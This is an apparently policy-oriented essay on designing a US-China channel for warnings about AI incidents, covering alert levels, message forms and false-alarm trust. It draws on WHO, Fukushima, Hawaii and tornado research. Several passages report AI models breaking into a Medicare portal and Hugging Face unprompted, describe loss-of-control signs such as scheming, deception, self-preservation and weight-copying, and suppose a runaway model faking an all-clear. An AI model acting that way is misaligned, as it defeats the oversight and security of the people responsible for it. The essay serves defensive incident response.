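The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. American officials have often found these lines useless in a crisis. After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that calls on existing hotlines had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room.

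At other times China refused to talk. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. The two militaries did not agree to resume high-level talks until November 2023.

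Better equipment would not have solved this, because a call between defence ministers is a political event and refusing it is a way to show anger. The nuclear centres have an advantage because a duty officer can acknowledge a form without conceding anything. A written message also reaches the other side even if it refuses to reply, unlike a phone call that nobody answers.

An AI channel should therefore use written messages first, with a phone line for questions. Duty officers in both countries would need standing permission to acknowledge a message without asking anyone. Either government could still order its staff to stay silent during a dispute, but it would have a harder time claiming later that it had not known about the warning.

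### What a government can pass on

Private companies hold most of the evidence about AI incidents, so Al-Sayed thinks copying the nuclear centres would be pointless unless states also regulate those companies. She notes that US rules mostly let companies decide what to share. She also worries that a channel between governments would distract from the developers, who are responsible for the failures.

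The Australian delays largely support her view. Even if a government channel had passed on OpenAI's email instantly, the Prime Minister's office would still have waited 83 days. Requiring OpenAI to report the incident within 24 hours of recording it would have cut that wait by 28 days. Only better monitoring at the company or in Australia could have shortened the first 54 days.

A government that finds an intrusion can still ask the other government about it, and the question gives that government a reason to contact its companies.

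OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates, and Kwon said the company would support mandatory reporting. It is setting up a taskforce of outside Australian experts that is due to propose better reporting rules before the end of 2026. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI's promise is useful in the meantime, but it does not bind competitors, and the company could abandon it under commercial pressure.

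### Rules for delivering a warning

Each government should name one contact point and give its details to the other government and every major AI developer. The contact point should be an office that already has technical staff on duty at night, such as a national cybersecurity operations centre. It also needs a backup in another building, with separate telephone and internet connections.

Public inboxes would still be useful for tips from strangers, but developers of advanced AI should not have to use them. The contact point could give each developer a digital key for signing its messages. Staff could then separate a signed report from hoaxes in seconds and forward it before checking its contents.

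A person at the receiving end should acknowledge every message within an hour. An automatic reply would not count, because it shows only that the message reached a computer. If no acknowledgement came, the sender would telephone and then try the backup. Under this rule, OpenAI would have known by 3:42 a.m. on 10 September that nobody had read its email.

A company should normally warn its own government, which then warns the other government. The company could tell the affected organisation directly at the same time, as OpenAI did, if law and politics allow. An American developer may be unable or unwilling to write to a Chinese ministry, so it needs the official route more for China than for an allied country.

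At the receiving end, the contact point should send the warning to several people at once:

- the operators of the affected systems
- the national team that defends computer networks
- the military officers who would otherwise see only an intrusion
- a senior official who can approve a response

Services Australia checked the report before telling national officials. Sending unconfirmed warnings to senior officials will waste some of their time, but that is acceptable if only signed messages from known senders are passed on this way and each one is clearly marked as unconfirmed.

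After acknowledging a message, the receiver would have another hour to reach everyone on the list. Because checks on an incident that may be spreading would be limited to one hour, a warning would reach everyone within three hours of the first suspicion.

The message should fit on one page. The sample form below has ten fields, filled in as OpenAI could have done when it sent its email. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which would have avoided the confusion between 18 and 19 June.

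| Field | What the sender enters | Example from the Medicare incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Number and type | Serial number, and whether this is a consultation, notification, update or test | 001, notification |
| 2. Sender | Office, and a phone number that someone answers at any hour | OpenAI's security team, through the US contact point |
| 3. Time sent | Date and time in UTC | 9 September, 16:42 |
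| 4. Event | One sentence of fact, without blame | A model under evaluation ran commands on a government server without permission |
| 5. Start and discovery | When the event began and when the sender found it | Began 18 June, 18:00–19:00; found by 12 August |
| 6. Systems affected | Names and network addresses in the receiving country | Medicare Statistics Reporting Service |
| 7. Current state | Whether the event is continuing, and what the sender has stopped | No sign of continuing access; the hole may still be open |
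| 8. Confidence | Low, medium or high, with the sources of evidence | High, from OpenAI's own records only |
| 9. Not yet known | Important points the sender has not settled | Whether the model took credentials |
| 10. Request and next update | What the receiver should do, and when it will hear more | Close the hole and change credentials; update in 24 hours |

The ninth field would have prevented the most misleading part of the real email. A sender who writes that it has found no evidence of stolen credentials may have searched thoroughly or may not have searched yet. If the sender lists the question as open instead, the receiver knows to take precautions, and the sender has nothing to retract if it later finds that credentials were stolen.

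The form has no field for blame, but the sender can use the fourth field to claim that nobody ordered the model to act. Before the channel opens, officials should agree on the Chinese and English wording of every field and, where possible, on standard answers. An engineer filling in the form at night can then choose from a list, which leaves only a few sentences to translate.

Both governments should send test messages at random hours, including weekends and public holidays, and record how long the other side takes to acknowledge them. Some tests should continue past the contact point to the network defenders and the senior official, because the Norwegian notice and the Australian email both got stuck after arriving.

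Frequent tests would find faults that occasional ones miss. If the receiver fails to acknowledge one message in ten, there is a 28% chance that a year of monthly tests would pass without a failure, and officials might conclude that the channel worked. With weekly tests, the chance is 0.4%.

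## Setting alert levels, raising them and calling them off

Officials who receive a warning need to know how much to do about it and when they can stop. Governments can agree on a single on-or-off alarm or on a scale with several levels, and WHO has tried both. A single alarm leaves only one threshold to argue about, but officials may hesitate to raise it because they must choose between silence and the strongest signal they have. A scale lets them start lower, but each extra level adds another threshold to disagree about.

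### How WHO declares an emergency

WHO's main alarm is the public health emergency of international concern. An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, poses a health risk to other countries through the spread of disease, and may need a coordinated international response. Most events that states notify to WHO fall well short of these criteria.

The Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency, normally after consulting a committee of outside experts, whose advice is not binding. If the Director-General and the affected country agree that there is an emergency, the Regulations allow a declaration before the committee meets. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General must consult the committee before deciding, but the country has no veto. The Director-General also issues temporary recommendations to governments, which expire after three months unless WHO renews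 them.

| Outbreak | WHO first knew | Declaration | Wait | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 days | Fewer than 50 confirmed cases in Mexico and the United States |
| Ebola | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | 1,711 confirmed, probable and suspected cases in four countries, with 932 deaths |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries |

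The 2009 declaration was quick, and the virus did spread around the world. The problem was a separate six-phase scale for pandemic influenza. Phase 5 meant sustained spread in two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 meant the virus was also spreading in another region. Neither definition included severity. WHO moved to phase 6 on 11 June, while its Director-General, Margaret Chan, described the pandemic as moderate in severity. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, so geographic spread alone triggered large purchases, and many people later concluded that WHO had exaggerated.

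WHO had enough evidence to declare the 2014 Ebola emergency much earlier. Liberia confirmed cases by the end of March, so the disease had already crossed a border. Internal emails published by the Associated Press in 2015 show that WHO officials worried in June about angering the affected countries and hurting their economies. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, though nobody can say how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved.

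The Covid-19 committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was split over whether to declare an emergency. China had 557 confirmed cases, and there were some in a few other countries. Several members thought it was too early to declare one when the only options were yes or no, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. When it met again on 30 January and agreed that there was an emergency, China had about 14 times as many confirmed cases, partly because of wider testing. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency a week earlier. The declaration did not commit countries to anything, however, and the panel also found that many did too little in February.

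### The pandemic emergency and Ebola in 2026

Member states responded by adding a level above the existing alarm instead of below it. Negotiators discussed an "early action alert" but left it out of the 2024 amendments. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes the addition, called a pandemic emergency, as a new warning level. Under the World Health Assembly's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), it is an international health emergency that comes from a communicable disease and meets four further conditions:

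- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what their health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, fair and stronger international action across government and society.

A high risk of meeting the first three conditions is enough, so WHO need not wait for hospitals to fill. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) points out that in January 2020 the ordinary emergency was the highest level of alarm in international law. WHO called Covid-19 a pandemic that March, but the word had no legal effect under the Regulations.

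WHO used the amended rules in May 2026, for an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare form of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Laboratories confirmed the virus in eight of 13 samples on 15 May, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency two days later. According to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Congo's Ituri province then had eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases. Two more people had tested positive in Uganda's capital, with no apparent link between them. Tedros argued that the unlinked cases and the high share of positive samples pointed to a much larger outbreak than the one detected. WHO corrected its statement the same day because a reported case in Kinshasa had tested negative, but the decision to declare an emergency did not depend on that case.

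Anderson (2026) reported in *WHO*, an article for Health Policy Watch, that the Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the expert committee, which no Director-General had done before. The committee met two days later and agreed. This is a good model for an AI channel, where one official could raise the level at once and experts could review the decision soon afterwards. The quick declaration did not make up for slow detection, though. WHO officials thought the outbreak had begun a couple of months earlier, and the usual tests, designed for another strain, had missed it.

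WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Congo by 17 November. The next day, Tedros kept the emergency in force. WHO had rejected the higher alert level in May and again in August, when it published *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The same level therefore covered both eight confirmed cases and more than 11,000, so an official who knew only the level would not have known that the outbreak had grown.

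WHO provided the missing detail through risk ratings and advice that varied by country. In May the committee rated the risk as high nationally and regionally but low globally. WHO told affected countries to screen departing travellers, neighbouring ones to prepare laboratories and response teams, and all others to keep their borders open. The United States barred citizens of the Congo and Uganda from entering anyway. An AI channel could also set alert levels by place, since a model loose in one country's networks may pose little immediate danger elsewhere.

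### Fukushima's three ratings

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 1 to 7, with 0 for events that do not matter for safety. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. The country where the event happens rates it by its effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers that contain radiation, and the failure of safety measures.

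After the tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japanese regulators gave the Fukushima Daiichi plant a provisional rating of 4 on 12 March. France's nuclear safety authority put the accident at 6 on 15 March. The Japanese regulators raised their rating to 5 on 18 March. They raised it to 7 on 12 April after estimating that the reactors had released the equivalent of 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131. The threshold for a 7 is several tens of thousands of terabecquerels.

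Most of that release had happened in March, so the rating rose to Chernobyl's level after emissions had fallen sharply. The new rating reflected better estimates of the earlier release, but people could easily take it as a sign that the reactors were getting worse. The scale also had no higher level to separate Fukushima from Chernobyl, which had released roughly ten times as much.

The low early ratings did not stop Japan's government from ordering people within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave on 12 March, the day of the first rating. INES is a tool for explaining events to the public, and its guidance warns against using it to decide on emergency measures. An AI alert level, by contrast, has to guide action, so it needs to reflect what officials know in the first hour. Whenever they change the level, they should state whether the incident itself has changed or only the evidence about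 it.

### Hawaii's 38 minutes

On 13 January 2018 an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile alert ending "This is not a drill" to phones across the state.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | Phones receive the alert |
| 8:10 | The US military's Pacific Command confirms that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but sends nothing to people who already have it |
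| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:24 | Governor David Ige posts one too, and later explains that he did not know his Twitter password |
| 8:45 | Phones receive a correction |

Hawaii officials took three minutes to learn that the alert was false and another 35 to tell everyone who had received it. The Federal Communications Commission found that the state's emergency agency had no prepared message for a false alert. Staff had to write one, work out which type of message to use and consult the federal emergency agency. Afterwards, Hawaii prepared a correction message for future false alerts and required two people to send any alert.

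An AI channel should have a correction template ready in Chinese and English before it opens. The contact point should keep a list of everyone who received each warning, so that it can send any correction to the same people by the same route. It is sensible to require a second signature to send an alert, but the duty officer should be able to withdraw a mistaken alert without one.

An all-clear can also be false, because a runaway model that had taken over the sender's computers could send one, perhaps with a valid digital key. The receiver should therefore confirm any all-clear by phoning the sender on a number it already has on file before relaxing its defences.

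### Levels proposed for AI

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, has proposed a scale for loss of control with five warning levels above a baseline of zero (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). The levels depend on seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and a gradual drift in behaviour.

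| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs anywhere |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different uses, or two signs together in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
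| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is happening at scale |

The scale is meant to track overall risk, much as Britain's terrorism threat level does, so it shouldn't be expected to grade single incidents well. Even when it is used as intended, the current level is unclear. The paper takes no position on it, but reports that all seven signs have appeared in research and in real use, which would rule out levels 0 and 1. It also treats insecure AI-written code as pursuit of the wrong goal, and cites a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of the code in more than 7,700 files. On a literal reading, that could already count as widespread incidents, which would mean level 4. None of the criteria covers lowering the level.

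Counting signs is also risky because the signs overlap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify a model copying its own weights to avoid replacement as both scheming and self-preservation, so one act can provide the two signs needed for level 3.

Chinese officials use four levels. In September 2025 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued an emergency guide for generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories and divides the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). The December 2024 draft graded incidents from "general" up to "particularly severe" (summarised by Digital Policy Alert, 2024). The final guide grades them partly by the importance of the services and data affected and by business losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response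 guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). A model that escaped without damaging anything could therefore get a low grade.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Both lines apply to a model's capabilities, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They would help an officer judge how dangerous a model could be if it escaped, but not whether it had escaped.

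Numbered alert levels could cause a serious misunderstanding, because level 1 is the most severe in China's general emergency system but the mildest in the American proposal. A "level 1" warning from Washington could alarm Beijing for no reason. The two governments should agree on words for the levels and avoid numbers and colours.

### Whether two assessors would agree

On the American scale, an assessor could place the OpenAI model that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal at any level from 1 to 4. Level 1 could apply because the company was still training and evaluating the model, and level 2 because this was an isolated intrusion into a real government server. Level 3 is defensible because OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face. Level 4 is possible if getting past the server's protection counts as undermining safety mechanisms. The criteria are joined by "and/or",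 so an assessor needs to find only one that fits.

Assessors would agree more often on a coarser scale, but it would be less useful. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events by severity and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. Its three categories are deviation, which covers limited harm; bounded loss of control, which covers great damage that people can still contain at a high cost; and strict loss of control, which covers human extinction. Most assessors would call the Medicare incident a deviation, but they would also give that label to nearly every incident a warning channel is likely to carry in its first years. Persistence is still worth scoring, because a small intrusion that nobody can stop is more urgent than a larger one that has ended.

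The trial on invented cases suggested earlier for the trigger list could test a scale too. The share of cases on which officers agree can be misleading, because those who give most cases the lowest level will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two officers agree on 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. If each gives the lowest level to 16 cases and the next level to four, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and kappa is only 0.06. If each had spread the cases evenly over four levels, chance agreement would be 25% and kappa 0.6. The test should therefore include enough serious cases. Officials should separately count the disagreements that would change what the receiver does, since only those matter in an emergency.

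### Separate scores and three levels

Officers should score severity, spread and confidence separately and send all three scores with the alert level, because a single number doesn't show why an incident got its level. A 5% chance that a dangerous model has escaped and a certain but minor intrusion might both be rated mid-scale, although the first calls for an urgent check and the second for a repair.

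| Score | Severity, if the report is true | Spread now | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The model read or changed data, but no service stopped | Only machines the developer controls | 2% to 50% |
| Medium | The model took credentials or interrupted an important service | An outside network, with no known copies | 50% to 80% |
| High | Lives, critical infrastructure or military systems are in danger | Copies are running outside the developer's control | Above 80% |

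The confidence bands use the earlier illustrative thresholds for a call, a declaration of emergency and a shutdown. Three levels could follow from the scores:

| Level | When it applies | What the receiver promises | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Any other event that the two governments have agreed to report | Acknowledge within an hour, search its records and keep its logs | Expires after 72 hours unless the sender renews it |
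| Alert | Medium or high confidence, with medium severity or spread; or low confidence, with high severity or spread | The same, plus protect the affected systems and share findings within 24 hours | Expires after seven days unless the sender renews it |
| Emergency | Medium or high confidence, with high severity or spread | The same, plus open a line between technical teams and bring together officials who can order a shutdown | Joint all-clear |

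No alert level requires the receiver to declare a legal emergency or disconnect anything. If one did, senders would hesitate to use it, as WHO hesitated to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014. The time limits are guesses that exercises should test.

The Medicare incident would have been rated an alert while the model was in the server. Spread was medium and confidence would have been high, so the rating would have been the same whether assessors scored severity as low or medium. Assessors could still disagree near other boundaries, especially over confidence, but they would see which score they differed on.

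### Who may raise and lower a level

A duty officer in either country should be able to issue a watch. The head of the contact point could raise it to an alert, and a named senior official, with a deputy always on call, could raise it to an emergency. Any of them could skip a level if the scores justified it, and technical experts would review each alert or emergency within 24 hours.

Unconfirmed alerts should expire so that none stays in force only because everyone has forgotten it. To renew one, the sender should have to give new evidence or explain why a check is taking longer. Otherwise renewal may become a habit. WHO declared an emergency over polio in 2014 and renewed it every few months for more than a decade. It had good reasons each time, but each renewal probably did less to make people treat polio as urgent.

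Before an alert expires, the receiver should ask the sender about it, in case the incident has disabled the sender's systems. If nobody settles what happened, both sides should record the alert as unresolved, because counting it as a false alarm would make the sender look less reliable than it was.

Lowering an emergency alert should require both governments to agree, because each can search only its own networks. Neither should leave the decision to the developer. If the governments still disagree after 48 hours, each could set the level for its own territory, so that neither could keep the other on alert indefinitely.

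### When an incident is over

Under WHO's rule, an Ebola outbreak is over once a country has gone 42 days without a new case, twice the longest usual time between infection and symptoms. Kenya and Nigeria had both started this countdown by mid-November 2026. Software has no similar limit, because a copied model can sit on a disk for years before someone runs it.

Officials can still estimate how much a quiet period should reassure them. Let r be the probability that a running copy survived the clean-up, and s the chance that one day's search would find it. After n days without a sign, the probability that a copy is still running is:

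r(1 − s)ⁿ / (r(1 − s)ⁿ + 1 − r)

If r is 30% and s, the chance that a day's search succeeds, is 20%, the probability falls below 2%, the illustrative threshold for making a first call, after 14 days of unsuccessful searches. If s is 5%, it takes 60 days. Officials should therefore base the waiting period on the quality of the search. The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, so repeating a scan that cannot detect the machine does not lower the probability.

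Even a good search would miss a dormant copy, so the all-clear should state that no copy is known to be running, list the networks that nobody has searched, and give the fingerprint of the model's file. If a copy turns up later, either government should be able to return the alert to emergency level at once, without first issuing a watch.

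## Keeping warnings believed after false alarms

The cost rule can account for the cry-wolf effect only if somebody knows roughly how much false alarms weaken the response to later warnings. Psychologists have measured this effect in experiments since the 1980s, and weather researchers have looked for it in tornado records and surveys. It appears in most of the experiments, but the field results are mixed.

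### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments in which he told people to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, they showed less fear, judging by signs such as heart rate. In some of the experiments, people heard three warnings in a row and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves acted as soon as the first warning began. If officials behave similarly, a reminder may not persuade them to act once they have dismissed the first message.

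In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students a computer task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% took an all-or-nothing approach. Alarm urgency and task difficulty had only modest effects on how often students responded.

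Matching is a poor strategy when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. A student who cannot tell true alarms from false ones and responds to a quarter of all alarms will miss three quarters of the true ones. In the earlier example, 4.5% of the monitor's flags were real. Officials who matched that rate would check only one real escape in 22, even if the cost rule required them to check every flag. The fixed duties at each alert level would help because a tired officer would not have to decide whether each warning deserves a search.

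LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, compared giving fewer false alarms with stating a probability as ways of keeping people's trust. Students looked after a town's roads for 60 winter nights in a computer game. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised the students when to salt, using a different threshold for each group. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the nights.

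| Chance of freezing that triggers advice to salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 |

Students who received the most false alarms followed the advice less and made worse decisions than those whose warnings used the 20% threshold. LeClerc and Joslyn called this cry-wolf effect moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms and added four misses, but did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality.

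Showing students the chance of freezing next to the same 20% advice worked better. They followed the advice more often, and their average expected cost fell from about $1,050 a night to $991, compared with a best possible result of $920. Their trust also rose, although this difference could have been due to chance.

False alarm ratios in the game ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the results don't show what happens when 95% of warnings are false, as might be the case with early AI warnings. In an earlier version, students who began with a month of inaccurate forecasts did not regain trust when the forecasts improved. The first few warnings on a new channel may therefore affect trust more than later ones.

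### Why the tornado studies disagree

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so they can be used to study the effects of false alarms outside the laboratory. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. But casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warning.

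Three later studies asked people directly. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people about what they had done in response to a tornado warning within the previous month. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, asked people how they would respond to a hypothetical warning. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states.

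| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result when false alarms were higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual ratio | What people said they had done | Less protective action |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | What people said they had done | No significant difference |
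| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | What people said they would do | Less trust and less protective action |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual ratio | What people said they had done | No significant difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | What people said they had done | More protective action |

The actual false alarm ratio and the one people perceive are barely related, so it matters which one researchers use. About 65% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although most areas had a ratio above 50%. They also disagreed on what the term means. About 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% described a warning given without good reason. The National Weather Service has no routine way of telling people that a warning was false, so they have to work it out for themselves.

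In that survey, people in a county with an actual false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher were estimated to have about 18% lower odds of taking protective action. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result, and Lim and colleagues did not find the same effect. One possible reason is that about 30% of the people in the later surveys lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false. Some of those counties probably had very few warnings, so their ratios were a poor measure of what residents had experienced.

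The opposite result for perceived false alarms may arise because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and are also more likely to take shelter. If so, noticing false alarms does not make them cautious.

Officials on an AI channel would keep a log of how each warning ended, so the false alarm ratio they perceive should be close to the actual one. The two studies that found an effect of the actual ratio are therefore probably the better guide. In those studies, people responded less when the ratio was higher, but they did not stop responding.

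Repeated alerts may wear people down even when the alerts are accurate. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study more than 3,000 air alerts. People moved quickly after an alert in the spring of 2022 but much less by late summer. The response declined even where alerts were more reliable, and it declined most steeply where people had recently spent a long time under alert. By the study's estimate, 8% to 15% of civilian casualties later in the period could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

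An AI channel should therefore limit both its false alarms and the total time it spends on alert. The expiry dates suggested earlier would help, because a watch that lasts for weeks could tire the receiver even if it turns out to be justified.

### Israel in May and October 1973

Israel in 1973 is the best-known case of a government that hesitated after a false alarm. Intelligence reports that spring suggested Egypt would soon attack. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on alert and called up some reservists, at a cost of millions of dollars. No attack came. Egyptian and Syrian forces gathered near the borders again in the autumn, and Zeira again judged war unlikely. The government did not order a large mobilisation until the morning of 6 October, and Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon.

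The alarm in May probably did make Israel's leaders more hesitant, partly because Zeira gained standing by being right when the chief of staff was wrong. But an official who always predicts peace will be right almost every time, so one correct prediction was weak evidence of good judgement. Egypt also exploited the cry-wolf effect by holding so many exercises and call-ups during the year that the last one looked routine. A hostile group could do the same to an AI warning channel by provoking false alarms before a real attack.

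Historians usually give other causes more weight. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, blamed intelligence officers' fixed belief that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The officers had held this belief since before May. Israeli leaders also underrated the Arab armies and expected their regular troops to hold the front until reservists arrived. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph puts much of the blame on Zeira for letting his superiors believe that special listening devices in Egypt were switched on when they were not.

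The warning in May might have been correct. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, later said he had planned to attack then but postponed for political reasons. If Israeli analysts had recorded the episode as a possible postponement, they would have had a reason to worry more in October.

### Trust after the 2009 influenza pandemic

The 2009 flu pandemic was not a false alarm. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and researchers later estimated that between 150,000 and 575,000 people had died in the first year. But it was far milder than many people had feared, and much of the vaccine that governments had bought went unused.

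Bangerter and colleagues surveyed the same 602 people in Switzerland in spring 2009 and again a year later. Their trust in almost every institution had fallen, although they still had moderate to high trust in medical organisations and WHO. Most respondents also thought the vaccine might have unknown side effects, and many blamed the media for causing panic.

The change in France was larger. Peretti-Watel and colleagues compared national surveys and found that the share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. The later survey took place during and just after a controversial vaccination campaign, so some respondents were probably thinking of that campaign's vaccine.

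These surveys cannot separate disappointment with the warning from worries about the vaccine, its price and the companies that sold it. They also measured opinions, not what people would do in the next emergency. For an AI channel, the French figures suggest that an expensive or unpopular response could damage trust more than the warning itself. This supports keeping responses at the early alert levels inexpensive and easy to reverse.

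### Warnings about AI that critics called exaggerated

AI developers and officials have given several warnings that critics later dismissed. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. Many researchers accused the company of hype. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The critics were right about GPT-2, but the danger was real, and within a few years Russian military intelligence was funding influence campaigns that used AI-generated news.

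In June 2023 Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, said that nobody knew how soon AI might become dangerous and that two years was at the extreme end of experts' predictions. Some newspapers reported this as a warning that AI could kill many people within two years. Two years passed without such a disaster, and a reader who had seen only the headlines would reasonably have counted the warning as a false alarm.

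Sceptics have also been wrong about what AI models can do on their own. After Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude Code to carry out most of an espionage campaign, some security specialists doubted that the model could have done so much of the work alone. They may have been right about that campaign, but the following summer OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal without anyone asking them to.

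### The 2026 argument over "doomerism"

Critics call the belief that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe "doomerism". The argument over it became much louder in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI might wipe out humanity within a few years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, estimated about a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone in the next decade or so. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down on 12 September.

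President Trump rejected these warnings two days later. He called the concerns a "hoax" in a phone call that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, answered on stage at a conference in California (Kobie, 2026, *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*). He also called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Huang later questioned Amodei about his warnings at the White House (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*).

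A common objection is that AI companies benefit from frightening people. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity also looks worth a huge investment, and that the extinction story distracts from damage AI is already doing. Serazio (2026) makes a similar point about marketing in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, called the panic a political ploy and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

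Other critics focus on evidence. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that Coxon gave few details of how the disaster would happen and that journalists repeated round numbers such as 10% without asking where they came from. He thinks exaggerated warnings have left people unsure what to believe, which is the cry-wolf effect. He also writes that none of the predicted harms, including loss of control, has happened. That is too strong, since the Medicare intrusion had become public two weeks earlier, although it was far less serious than the catastrophe Coxon described.

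The argument about motives has good replies. Coxon gave up his job, and calling for the whole industry to slow down is an unusual way to promote a product. People who reject the warnings have interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need. Marcus criticizes extinction talk in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but he defends Coxon against false claims about his career and values his account of what people inside the laboratories think. He considers some of what Coxon said true and some speculative.

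A quiet year also does little to refute Hubinger's estimate. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 1% a year, leaving a 99% chance that nothing happened in the first year. Sceptics can fairly complain that people who make such forecasts must wait many years to earn trust by being right. To be believed sooner, people giving warnings need to include smaller claims that others can check within months.

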